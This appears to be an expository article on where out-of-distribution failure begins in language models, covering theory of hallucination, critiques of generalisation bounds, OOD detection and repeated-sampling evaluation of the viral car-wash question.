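# Where out-of-distribution failure begins in language models

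## What it means for a prompt to lie outside a training set

In machine learning, an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is rare or absent in the data a model was trained on. The idea is older than chatbots. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier that is trained on pictures of dogs sitting on grass and then given a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. When a large language model, the type of program behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers a question wrongly, an easy explanation is that its training had not prepared it for the question. That is sometimes right, but a model can be wrong for several other reasons, and the explanation is hard to check because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data.

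### How a model learns, and from what

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining it processes a huge corpus, much of it from the web. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe the resulting model as an approximation of the distribution of the training text in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

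Post-training comes next, and for models that reason step by step, it typically begins with worked examples. According to Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, each example consists of a problem, a chain of reasoning and a final answer, and most problems come with only one chain or a few. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model attempts problems, an automatic check marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. All of this is training data, so someone who finds no examples of a type of problem in the web corpus can't conclude that the model was never trained on it, because a post-training set might contain thousands.

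The training distribution is how often each kind of text occurs in a model's training data, including post-training data. Its support is the set of inputs that could occur under it. Density is how common a given kind of input is within the support.

A prompt can be unfamiliar in two ways. Its kind may be rare in the training data, which places it inside the support at low density, or absent, which places it outside the support. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, use this distinction to design their experiments on small computer programs. A model has some examples of a rare kind to learn from, but it can succeed on an absent kind only by using skills it learned from other material.

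A model's output does not show whether a prompt lies outside the support of the training distribution. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that language models commonly give every string a probability above zero. A model will therefore continue any prompt, usually in fluent prose.

The term "out-of-distribution" is also hard to apply to a single prompt, because the textbook definition compares two whole distributions. Tamang and colleagues call test data out-of-distribution when the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers differs from the one in training. A single prompt has no distribution, so calling it out-of-distribution requires first deciding what kind of prompt it is, which takes a measure of similarity.

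### A worked example: sums in base 9

In a hypothetical training set, two-digit sums such as 27 + 35 are common, five-digit sums are rare, and sums in base 9 never occur. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 35 equals 63, not 62. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models of that time on base-9 addition. Real corpora surely contain some base-9 arithmetic (Wu and colleagues remark that it is "not a novel concept"), so its absence here is an assumption made for the example.

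A large corpus could easily include all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and any particular one, such as 48,213 + 90,677, has probably never appeared anywhere. Whether that prompt is absent or merely rare depends on what one compares, and the base-9 prompt raises the same problem.

| Compared by | 48,213 + 90,677 | 27 + 35 in base 9 |
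|---|---|---|
| Wording | Absent as an exact string | Absent as an exact string, but three words away from a very common one |
| Topic | Familiar (arithmetic) | Familiar (arithmetic) |
| Structure | Rare (long numbers) | Familiar (two short numbers and a plus sign) |
| Procedure needed | Familiar, if the model adds column by column | New carrying rule, unless the model converts to base 10 and back |

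The data alone cannot fill in the bottom row, because the answer also depends on what the model learned. To do five-digit sums, a model that had memorised a table of two-digit results would need something entirely new, while one that had learned to add by columns would need only more steps of the same routine.

The type of shift also depends on what counts as the input. Tamang and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer to any given input doesn't, from semantic shift, in which the relation between input and answer changes. Switching from base 10 to base 9 is a semantic shift if the input is only "27 + 35", because the right answer changes. It is a covariate shift if the input is the whole prompt, including the words "in base 9", because the prompt is new but its right answer hasn't changed.

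Voigt and colleagues address this by measuring distance in behaviour and distance in structure separately. The first compares the outputs that two programs compute, and the second compares how the programs are put together. The expressions x + x and 2 × x have the same behaviour but different structures. A test program can therefore be close to the training set in behaviour but far from it in structure.

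Interpolation and extrapolation need a stated measure too. Interpolation means answering inputs between training examples, and extrapolation means answering inputs beyond them. The usual geometric definition treats each example as a point and "between" as inside the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around pins on a board. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this definition isn't useful when each example has many coordinates. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point is likely to land inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. That is roughly 11 trillion points at 100 dimensions and about 6 × 10^27 at 200. Nearly every new input then counts as extrapolation, including the many that models handle well.

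In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputed the conclusion, finding that most test items fell inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks, just before the output. Balestriero and colleagues had also looked at internal representations and found very little interpolation once they used 30 dimensions, so the two papers disagree on the facts as well as their interpretation. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that nearness to the training examples tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. This finding is more useful because it suggests asking how far a prompt lies from the data, using a stated distance measure, before asking whether it lies inside or outside.

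### The edge of the data and the edge of competence

Even if someone chose a measure and used it to find the exact edge of the training data, that edge would not show where the model starts to fail.

Models can succeed on inputs that are very unlikely to have been in their training data. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models additions and multiplications in base 10 and base 7, using numbers of one to ten digits. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once in 32 attempts, including the ten-digit sums, almost none of which can have appeared in training. Models can also succeed with unusual number bases. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a test that varied the base.

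Models also fail on ordinary questions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. A likely cause is that the model processes tokens rather than letters. We therefore can't infer the limits of a model's training data from the limits of its ability, or the reverse, and a wrong answer to an unusual question is only weak evidence that the model failed because the question was unusual.

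### Other reasons for a wrong answer

The most common term is hallucination, which means a plausible false statement produced by a model, whatever the cause. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Questions about birthdays are common, but the model lacked this obscure fact and gave a date instead of abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions have no findable answer, and no amount of training data would help with those.

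Sampling noise may also explain a failure. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes names G12D. Arithmetic results from Liu and colleagues show that first attempts alone can make two different failures look similar. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest model they tested solved 8% of problems on the first attempt but 98% at least once in 32 attempts. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, it solved none, even with repeated attempts.

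By contrast, a model consistently repeats a falsehood it learned from its training text, whether a common misconception or a plain mistake. This is not an out-of-distribution failure, because the error comes from what the training text contained rather than from a lack of exposure to the right information.

Difficulty can also be mistaken for unfamiliarity. Models more often fail problems that require more steps or more exact bookkeeping, even when the problems are familiar. For example, GPT-4 did badly on letter puzzles designed to be unlike anything in its training. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 reached roughly human performance on such puzzles once it could run code to count letter positions. The puzzles were still just as unfamiliar, so the model's earlier failures came from trouble with counting.

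Difficulty also makes the base-7 results harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that, on average, 40% of base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts, compared with none of the base-10 addition problems, but the two tasks differ in operation as well as base. The multiplication answers also averaged 7,391 tokens, compared with 2,702 for addition, under a cap of 10,240, so some attempts may have been cut off before they finished.

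A model may even have the needed skill and not use it. Nguyen and colleagues gave reasoning models sums such as 6 + 3 in base 7. By default, the models mostly went straight to an answer. When the researchers forced the response to open with a word such as "Okay", which tends to trigger longer reasoning with more self-checking, performance rose by up to 60%. The training data was the same in both conditions, so a gap in the data cannot explain the errors that the new opening removed.

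### Why web-scale training hides the edge

With a small, fixed dataset, one could check whether a prompt lies outside it. Three obstacles make this difficult for current models, and the most obvious is secrecy. Voigt and colleagues point out that the corpora behind leading models often stay proprietary or opaque even when the developer releases the model. Without the data, nobody can measure how far a test question lies from it.

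Even when a training set is public, its size makes it hard to check whether a prompt lies outside it. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion words, and training sets hold several trillion. Computers can search the text for a phrase, but the relevant question is usually whether the text contains anything that would have taught the same skill, and a phrase search can't answer that.

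The breadth of the web makes this worse, because the corpus is full of near-equivalents: the same puzzle with other names, the same theorem in other notation, the same problem in different words (a semantic duplicate). Even a question written yesterday may have dozens of near-equivalents in the data. If the data contains a test question or its equivalent, the test is contaminated, and a right answer may be recall. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) says the boundary "became blurry". In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) treat the very definition of distribution shift as a fundamental open question for models trained on so much data. Some researchers therefore use data they control. The first experiments in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), for example, use a toy model trained on children's stories without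 typing errors, so a misspelt word is reliably new to it.

### What it takes to call a failure out-of-distribution

A wrong answer to an unusual question is weak evidence of out-of-distribution failure, because there are many other possible explanations. Showing that a failure is out-of-distribution requires four things.

1. The failure is repeatable. The model gets the prompt wrong across many samples, which rules out an unlucky draw.
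2. It covers a region. There is a describable set of related prompts, a failure region, on which the model fails far more often than on matched prompts outside the set.
3. Matched familiar prompts do not share it. Prompts of the same length and difficulty, but of a common kind, come out right.
4. It follows from missing training exposure. The relevant material is demonstrably rare or absent in the training data, and ideally the failure shrinks when someone adds that material and trains the model again.

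Requiring failures to occupy a region fits Yu and colleagues' argument that evaluation should establish where a model fails as well as whether it does. It also makes the claim useful, since users can avoid a region but not an isolated failure.

Matching an unfamiliar prompt with an equally difficult familiar one is hard. For a sum in base 9, the obvious comparison is the same sum in base 10, but Wu and colleagues concede that the two may differ in difficulty, since sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. To check that the model understood the instruction, they also asked it which number follows a given one in base 9. If it answers correctly, a wrong sum needs some other explanation. Comparing the unusual bases with one another is more informative. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and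 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer in text. If distance from base 10 made sums hard, the models should have done better in bases 9 and 11.

That is good evidence that familiarity has an effect, but the link to training exposure is still an inference. Wu and colleagues tested four closed models, so nobody outside the companies could check the reasonable assumption that base 9 was relatively rare in the training data.

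## What theory says about errors inside and outside the training distribution

Wu and colleagues had to assume that base 9 was rare in their models' training data. Theorists can avoid this problem by specifying what the data contains and then proving what follows. They have proved a good deal about a model's errors on test questions from its training distribution, but much less about its errors on questions from a different distribution.

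### Why a well-trained model still produces errors

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible strings of text into valid strings and errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Under this assumption, any error must come from how the model learns. Their main theorems concern base models, which have only been pretrained.

The central step relates writing to classifying. Imagine mixing statements from the training text with an equal number of random errors and asking of each one whether it is valid. A language model can act as the classifier: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

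error rate in generating ≥ 2 × (error rate in classifying) − |V|/|E| − calibration gap

Here |V| is the number of valid strings, which is usually tiny next to |E|. The calibration gap is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to the strings the classifier accepts.

The proof covers the two ways to misclassify. If the classifier accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the classification error rate. The classifier may also reject valid statements. If these make up 10% of the training distribution, a calibrated model puts about 10% of its probability on strings below the threshold. The valid strings there can hold at most |V|/|E| of it, so nearly all the rest goes to errors.

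Pretraining pushes the calibration gap towards zero. If the gap were large, training would not have reached its optimum, because rescaling the probabilities of the accepted strings would make the training text more probable. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

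### Facts that appear only once

Some classification problems have no pattern to learn. Knowing a million people's birthdays, for example, doesn't help predict the next person's. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples.

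Facts that appear only once in training matter, even though a model could memorise them, because they indicate how many facts the model never saw. Alan Turing devised this estimate. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species that turned up only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth. The model has no information about a birthday that never appeared in training. As noted in the proof, one could choose that birthday at random after training had finished, and the model would be exactly the same.

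With at least 99% probability, the theorem gives

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. Suppose the data holds 100 million statements of birthdays and 20 million of them concern people who appear only once. Then s is 20%, the two correction terms come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, and a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18.0% of birthday questions wrong. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the minimum drops to 7.7%, because the estimate is less certain. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that memorises what it has seen and guesses otherwise. In the larger example its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible.

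These errors don't require a change of distribution, since the theorem assumes that test questions come from the same source as the training questions. People who come up often, such as Einstein, aren't affected. The model lacks a single fact rather than a skill, and adding data would show the difference. Adding one person's birthday to the training set can teach the model that birthday but nobody else's, whereas adding sums in base 9 should help with other sums in base 9.

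The same contrast limits the theorem to arbitrary facts. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), the original version of the argument, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, separated arbitrary facts from systematic ones, whose truth follows from rules. A five-digit sum is systematic, so its absence from the data does not force an error. For arbitrary facts, the 2026 paper reports that simulations by Miao and Kearns matched the prediction, with more novelty in the training set producing more hallucination.

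*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that a miscalibrated model can avoid the bound. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else, which would never hallucinate.

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. One of the original bounds weakened as the corpus grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava show that more data alone will not solve it once a model innovates.

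Their result depends heavily on the original paper's assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but plainly wrong for arithmetic, since a model that has learned to add can produce any number of new and true statements.

### Other causes, including distribution shift

A model can also fail on prompts that appeared many times in training, if it is the wrong kind of model. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". The right continuations are "her mind" and "his mind", so if the two prompts are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time,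 however often they occur in training.

They attribute DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK mainly to the same cause. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out letter by letter and counts correctly. They assume, but do not know, that the two models had similar training data. If they did, unfamiliarity cannot be the main reason for V3's mistake.

Kalai and colleagues give distribution shift its own short paragraph, with no theorem. They say that errors often stem from prompts that differ substantially from the training distribution, such as the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. But that riddle is old, and a web corpus probably contains many copies of it, so a model that gets it wrong may be failing for another reason. Kalai and colleagues also expect error rates to exceed the paper's bounds when real prompts differ from the training prompts,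 but they don't prove it.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Developers who choose models by these scores therefore favor models that guess when they don't know the answer.

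Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. When t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

Counting wrong answers may not show where a model's training data ends. If two models lack the same knowledge but one abstains where the other guesses, only the one that guesses will appear to fail.

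### A bound that cannot show failure

For test questions that do come from a different distribution, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, offer a bound of their own. Their subject is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and they argue that its success depends on how close the test questions are to the training data. The bound is

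R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

- R_test is the expected loss on test questions, where loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is.
- R_train is the average loss on the training examples, and n is the number of examples.
- B is the largest loss that any answer can incur.
- Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. To find it, take the set of question-and-answer pairs on whose probability the two distributions disagree most, and measure the disagreement. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and distributions with no overlap have a distance of 1.
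- δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails because of an unlucky training sample.

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0, then B is 1. With 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, the last term is about 0.012. If the model gets 2% of its training examples wrong and Δ is 0.1, the bound on its test error is about 23%. If Δ is 0.5, the bound is about 103%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

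Once the distance Δ exceeds one half, the middle term, 2BΔ, is larger than the maximum loss, so the bound gives no information. This is partly due to a loose step in the proof, since the loss is never negative and 2BΔ could be replaced with BΔ. But when training and test questions don't overlap, every test prompt lies outside the training support, Δ is 1, and even the tightened bound allows every answer to be wrong.

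A large upper bound on error also doesn't predict failure, because the model's actual error may be far lower. If a model is trained only on two-digit sums and tested only on five-digit ones, Δ is 1 whether the model learned to add by columns or memorised a table. Because Δ depends only on the data, the inequality is consistent with the model succeeding or failing on the longer sums.

The proof, in the paper's Appendix C.4, has another gap. To get the last term, Zhao and colleagues treat the losses on the n training examples as independent draws whose average should be close to the true expected loss. That is valid for a model chosen without using those examples. But training chooses the model's parameters to make those losses small, and the proof does not account for this.

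The formula fails for a model that has memorised 10,000 random sums of two five-digit numbers and nothing else. Its training loss is zero, and if it is tested on new sums from the same distribution, Δ is zero too, so the formula gives an error rate of at most 1.2%. But the model gets almost every new sum wrong, because it has memorised only 10,000 of the 8.1 billion possible sums. The formula would hold if R_train were measured on examples the model had not trained on. If R_train is measured on the training examples, the formula needs an extra term for the model's flexibility.

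Zhao and colleagues also present a theorem about a "failure threshold", beyond which the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the novelty of the task. The proof assumes that each new element multiplies the chance of success by some factor below one, independently of the others, so it effectively assumes the exponential decay rather than deriving it. The theorem states that the threshold is positive, but the proof sets it to the logarithm of a probability, divided by a positive number, which is never above zero. The formula therefore leaves no safe zone before the decline begins. The paper's real evidence comes from experiments on models trained from scratch on artificial data.

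### Why the convex hull is a poor boundary

Total variation distance compares whole distributions, but a boundary for single inputs would be more useful. The convex hull of the training data is the obvious candidate, but the theorem that Balestriero and colleagues cite shows that in high dimensions a new point almost always falls outside it.

High-dimensional shapes have nearly all their volume close to the surface. In a disc, about 10% of the area lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. In a 100-dimensional ball, the same outer layer holds 99.4% of the volume. A new point will therefore probably lie near the surface too, farther out in some direction than any training point. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concluded that generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation, even when training and test data come from the same distribution.

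That last condition disqualifies the hull as a boundary. Balestriero and colleagues tested standard image collections, whose test and training pictures come from the same source. When they used enough pixels from each picture, nearly all the test pictures fell outside the hull. The hull can also include points far from every training example. If the training points form a ring, its empty centre lies inside the hull.

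One reply is that the measurement should use a trained network's learned representation instead of pixels. This is the list of internal numbers the network computes for each input, and inputs it treats alike lie close together. Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this reply and tested a network trained on a large image collection. When they used 10 of the representation's 512 dimensions, 90% to 95% of test images lay inside the hull, but when they used 30, only 0% to 14% did.

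Bonnasse-Gahot objects that a network's internal numbers can be misleading. If two artificial neurons respond most strongly to different positions on a line, their pair of responses traces a curve as an input moves along the line. The responses to a position halfway between two training positions then lie off the straight segment joining the responses to those two, and so outside their hull. To undo such curves, Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in a classifier's last hidden layer into a handful and then restore them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and nearly all test images fell inside the hull in this compressed space.

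Compression can also create this result. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies inside the hull of the others, and applied eight common methods for reducing data to two dimensions. In two dimensions, many corners appeared surrounded by others. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that the compressed space keeps the information the classifier needs, but it doesn't show that the space keeps the geometry.

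Bonnasse-Gahot found that an image's distance to the training images predicts mistakes better than whether it falls inside their convex hull. The comparison used a 16-dimensional compressed space, where about half the test images fell inside the hull, and distance also predicted mistakes in the original 128-dimensional space. The experiments used small classifiers of handwritten digits and simple photographs, and one combination of network and dataset did not fit the pattern under some distance measures, so the result may not carry over to language models. If it does, the useful measure of unfamiliarity will depend on the model as well as the data, because each model learns its own representation.

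### When detecting unfamiliar inputs is learnable

One might train a detector to find the boundary, since none is given in advance. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) examines when that is possible, using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory. A task is learnable in this sense if some algorithm, given enough examples, reliably comes close to the best achievable performance for every distribution in a specified class. The paper measures performance by expected loss and by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. It concludes that an algorithm that succeeds in all scenarios might not exist, but identifies some in which detection is learnable.

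Guarantees for a detector trained only on familiar inputs require assumptions about what the unfamiliar inputs can be, for instance that they never look like familiar ones. Suppose two companies deploy the same detector, trained on the same ordinary prompts. At the first, the unfamiliar inputs are all poems in a rare dialect, so the best policy is to let apparent sums through. At the second, most are corrupted records that look exactly like ordinary sums, so if these are common enough, the best policy is to flag apparent sums. The detector can't learn which policy to use because its training data doesn't distinguish the two companies.

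Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) find the earlier theory too pessimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Uniform learnability requires a single number of examples to be enough for every case. Non-uniform learnability lets that number vary from case to case, and under it several of the negative results become positive. They also note that detection works reasonably well in practice. This is consistent with the negative theorems, which rule out a guarantee that covers every possible kind of unfamiliar input, because a practical detector for language models has to handle only the kinds it encounters.

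### One mechanism for right and wrong inferences

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar prompts would not separate right answers from wrong ones. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that when a model goes beyond newly learned facts, the same process produces both its correct inferences and its hallucinations. They call this process out-of-context reasoning: drawing conclusions by associating pieces of knowledge from separate training examples.

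They further trained five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. For example, the training data included a city for every person and a language for 20% of them. They then tested the models on the languages of the other 80%. In one version, the pairing followed the real world, so people who lived in Paris spoke French. In four others, it was arbitrary, with cities matched to the wrong languages or sports to kinds of music.

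Huang and colleagues ranked ten candidate answers by the model's probability for each, counting the top place as 0. With real pairings, the answer that fitted the pattern had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13. With arbitrary pairings, the averages ran from 0.15 to 4.55. If a model ranked the five answers of the right type (languages or kinds of music) first but in random order, the average would be 2, and 17 of the 20 combinations of model and arbitrary pairing scored lower than that. The models learned meaningless associations from as few as four people per group, though less firmly than the real ones, and Qwen-2-7B failed to learn two of the arbitrary ones.

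To explain this, Huang and colleagues analysed a network with a single attention layer, the component that lets a language model combine information from different words. They compared two versions that can represent the same functions. One stores a set of weights as a single matrix, and the other, like real models, stores it as the product of two matrices. Both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices inferred the missing answers.

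The difference comes from which of the many perfect fits training finds. With a single matrix, training tends to find the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. The weights that would link a test person to one language over another stay at zero, because no training example required them to change. With two matrices, training minimises the nuclear norm of their product, which is the sum of its singular values and tends to be small when many rows share one pattern. The solution with the smallest norm therefore gives people from the same city the same language, including people whose language never appeared in training.

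A model's margin is the amount by which the right answer outscores a wrong one, on a scale where every training answer has a margin of at least 1. The theorem shows that for a person whose language was missing, the margin is at least √(a/b) or 1, whichever is smaller, where a is the number of people per city whose language was known and b is the number whose language was missing. With 20% known and 80% missing, the margin is at least one half. The proof applies only to this one-layer network with fixed attention, so it is at most a plausible explanation for full-sized models.

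The derivation doesn't involve causes. The margin is the same whether living in Paris goes with speaking French or with programming in Java, because the training data contains the same pattern of co-occurrence in both cases. A good inference and a hallucination can therefore go equally far beyond the data, and the model can give them with equal confidence. They differ in whether the association holds in the world, which a few fine-tuning examples can't establish. The models' earlier knowledge may help a little, since the real pairings showed a stronger effect than the arbitrary ones, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is likely because the real pairings agree with pretraining. If the pretraining data had no information about an association, someone would have to check the answer against an outside source.

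## Repeating a question to separate chance errors from stable ones

### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in a widely shared post recommended walking.

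Some people took this as proof that AI isn't so intelligent. Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, suggested instead that a model can make such mistakes if it hasn't seen this kind of question before. A single wrong answer can't settle the matter, because it shows that the model can give that answer but not how often it does so or why.

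In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question once and then ten more times, forcing a choice between "walk" and "drive". On the single run, 11 of the 53 models gave the correct answer, "drive". Over the next ten runs, five models were right every time, 33 were never right and 15 gave mixed answers. The single run estimated the average accuracy well (21%, compared with 20% of the 530 later answers), but it was misleading about individual models. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the single run and wrong on all ten later runs, while GLM-4.7 was wrong on the single run and right on six of the ten. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said "drive".

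A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason. In its one success, Sonar argued that walking pollutes more than driving because the walker has to eat. Li and colleagues therefore paired each question with a version in which the hidden requirement doesn't apply, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that says "drive" out of habit gets only the original question right. They tested ten models on 100 such pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors when the requirement applied, but in 18% of trials it answered as if the requirement applied when it didn't.

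Models often did better when they reasoned before answering. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, May 2026) tried the question in consumer chat apps. Every GPT model failed with thinking switched off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in every mode. Horrocks ran each setting only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) found a much smaller effect across 100 brainteasers. Thinking added 3.3 percentage points to GPT-5.4's score and 3.0 to Claude Opus 4.6's. The comparison is harder to run on newer models. According to documentation from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 models may do no reasoning at all on seemingly easy prompts, even at a high setting.

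### What resampling measures

Resampling means sending a model the same prompt many times, in separate conversations with the same settings, and counting the right answers. The fraction of right answers estimates p, the model's chance of answering that prompt correctly. If the samples are independent, the chance of n wrong answers in a row is (1 − p)^n.

When p is 50%, five wrong answers in a row have a chance of 1 in 32. A tester with 1,000 such prompts would therefore see about 31 of them fail five times out of five by luck alone. Twenty wrong answers in a row have a chance of about one in a million. Lower success rates are harder to distinguish from zero:

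| True success rate | Chance of 5 wrong in a row | 10 in a row | 20 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

At the 95% confidence level, ten straight failures rule out only success rates above 26%, so some of the 33 models that never output "drive" in Wunderlich's ten runs may still do so occasionally. Twenty failures rule out rates above 14%, and 100 rule out rates above 3%.

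The estimate also applies only to the exact prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times and got 20 wrong answers. When Jo added instructions to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action, 17 of 20 answers were right. Adding facts about the user instead, including where the car was parked, produced only six right answers. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a wider range for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only the same kind of instructions, the model was right in all 20 runs, and in all 100 runs of a repeat. When those instructions were part of longer prompts like those companies use in products, it was right six times out of 20 with one prompt and never with another. A tester who tried only one of these prompts could have concluded that the model always succeeds or that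 it always fails.

Even the way an answer is read from a model can change the result. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was right in one of Wunderlich's ten runs. When Li and colleagues instead compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers, without letting it write anything first, it favoured "drive" in all six wordings they tried.

Rewording a question also guards against the opposite mistake of crediting a model with a skill when it has only learned the answer to one famous question. Marina Danilevsky, also of IBM, says that models have since learned the car wash question. But when Li and colleagues asked ten models in July 2026 whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, on average only 46% of a model's answers were "drive".

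### Scoring repeated answers

The score pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For one problem with success rate p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Testers usually draw more than k samples and use all of them. If c of n answers are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was right in four of Wunderlich's ten runs. There are 252 ways to pick five of those ten answers, and six of them contain only wrong ones, so its pass@5 is 98%.

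We can learn little about the model from that figure, since repeated coin tosses would score 97% on a two-way choice. The measure is more useful when a lucky guess is nearly impossible, as with long sums. In the base-7 addition results from Liu and colleagues, allowing 32 attempts raised the smallest model's score from 8% to 98%. If every problem had an 8% chance of success, 32 attempts would solve about 93% of them. The first-attempt failures were therefore spread over nearly all the problems, and there were few problems the model could not solve at all.

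Tang reports a stricter score, the share of questions that a model gets right in every run. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking gave the right answer 80.3% of the time, but it got only 74.0% of questions right in every run. This score depends heavily on the number of runs, because a model with an 80% chance of getting a question right will do so three times in a row 51% of the time and ten times in a row only 11% of the time. Tang's paper describes ten runs per question, but its total of 300 answers to 100 questions implies three.

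Repeated answers also affect the margin of error. Suppose a model always gets half of 100 questions right and always gets the other half wrong, and a tester samples each question seven times. Treating the 700 answers as independent gives a 95% margin of about 3.7 percentage points either way. The correct margin is about 9.8 points, because there are still only 100 questions and the repeats have added no information about others. In general, with K questions and n samples of each,

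variance of the average score = (variance of p between questions)/K + (average of p(1 − p))/(K × n)

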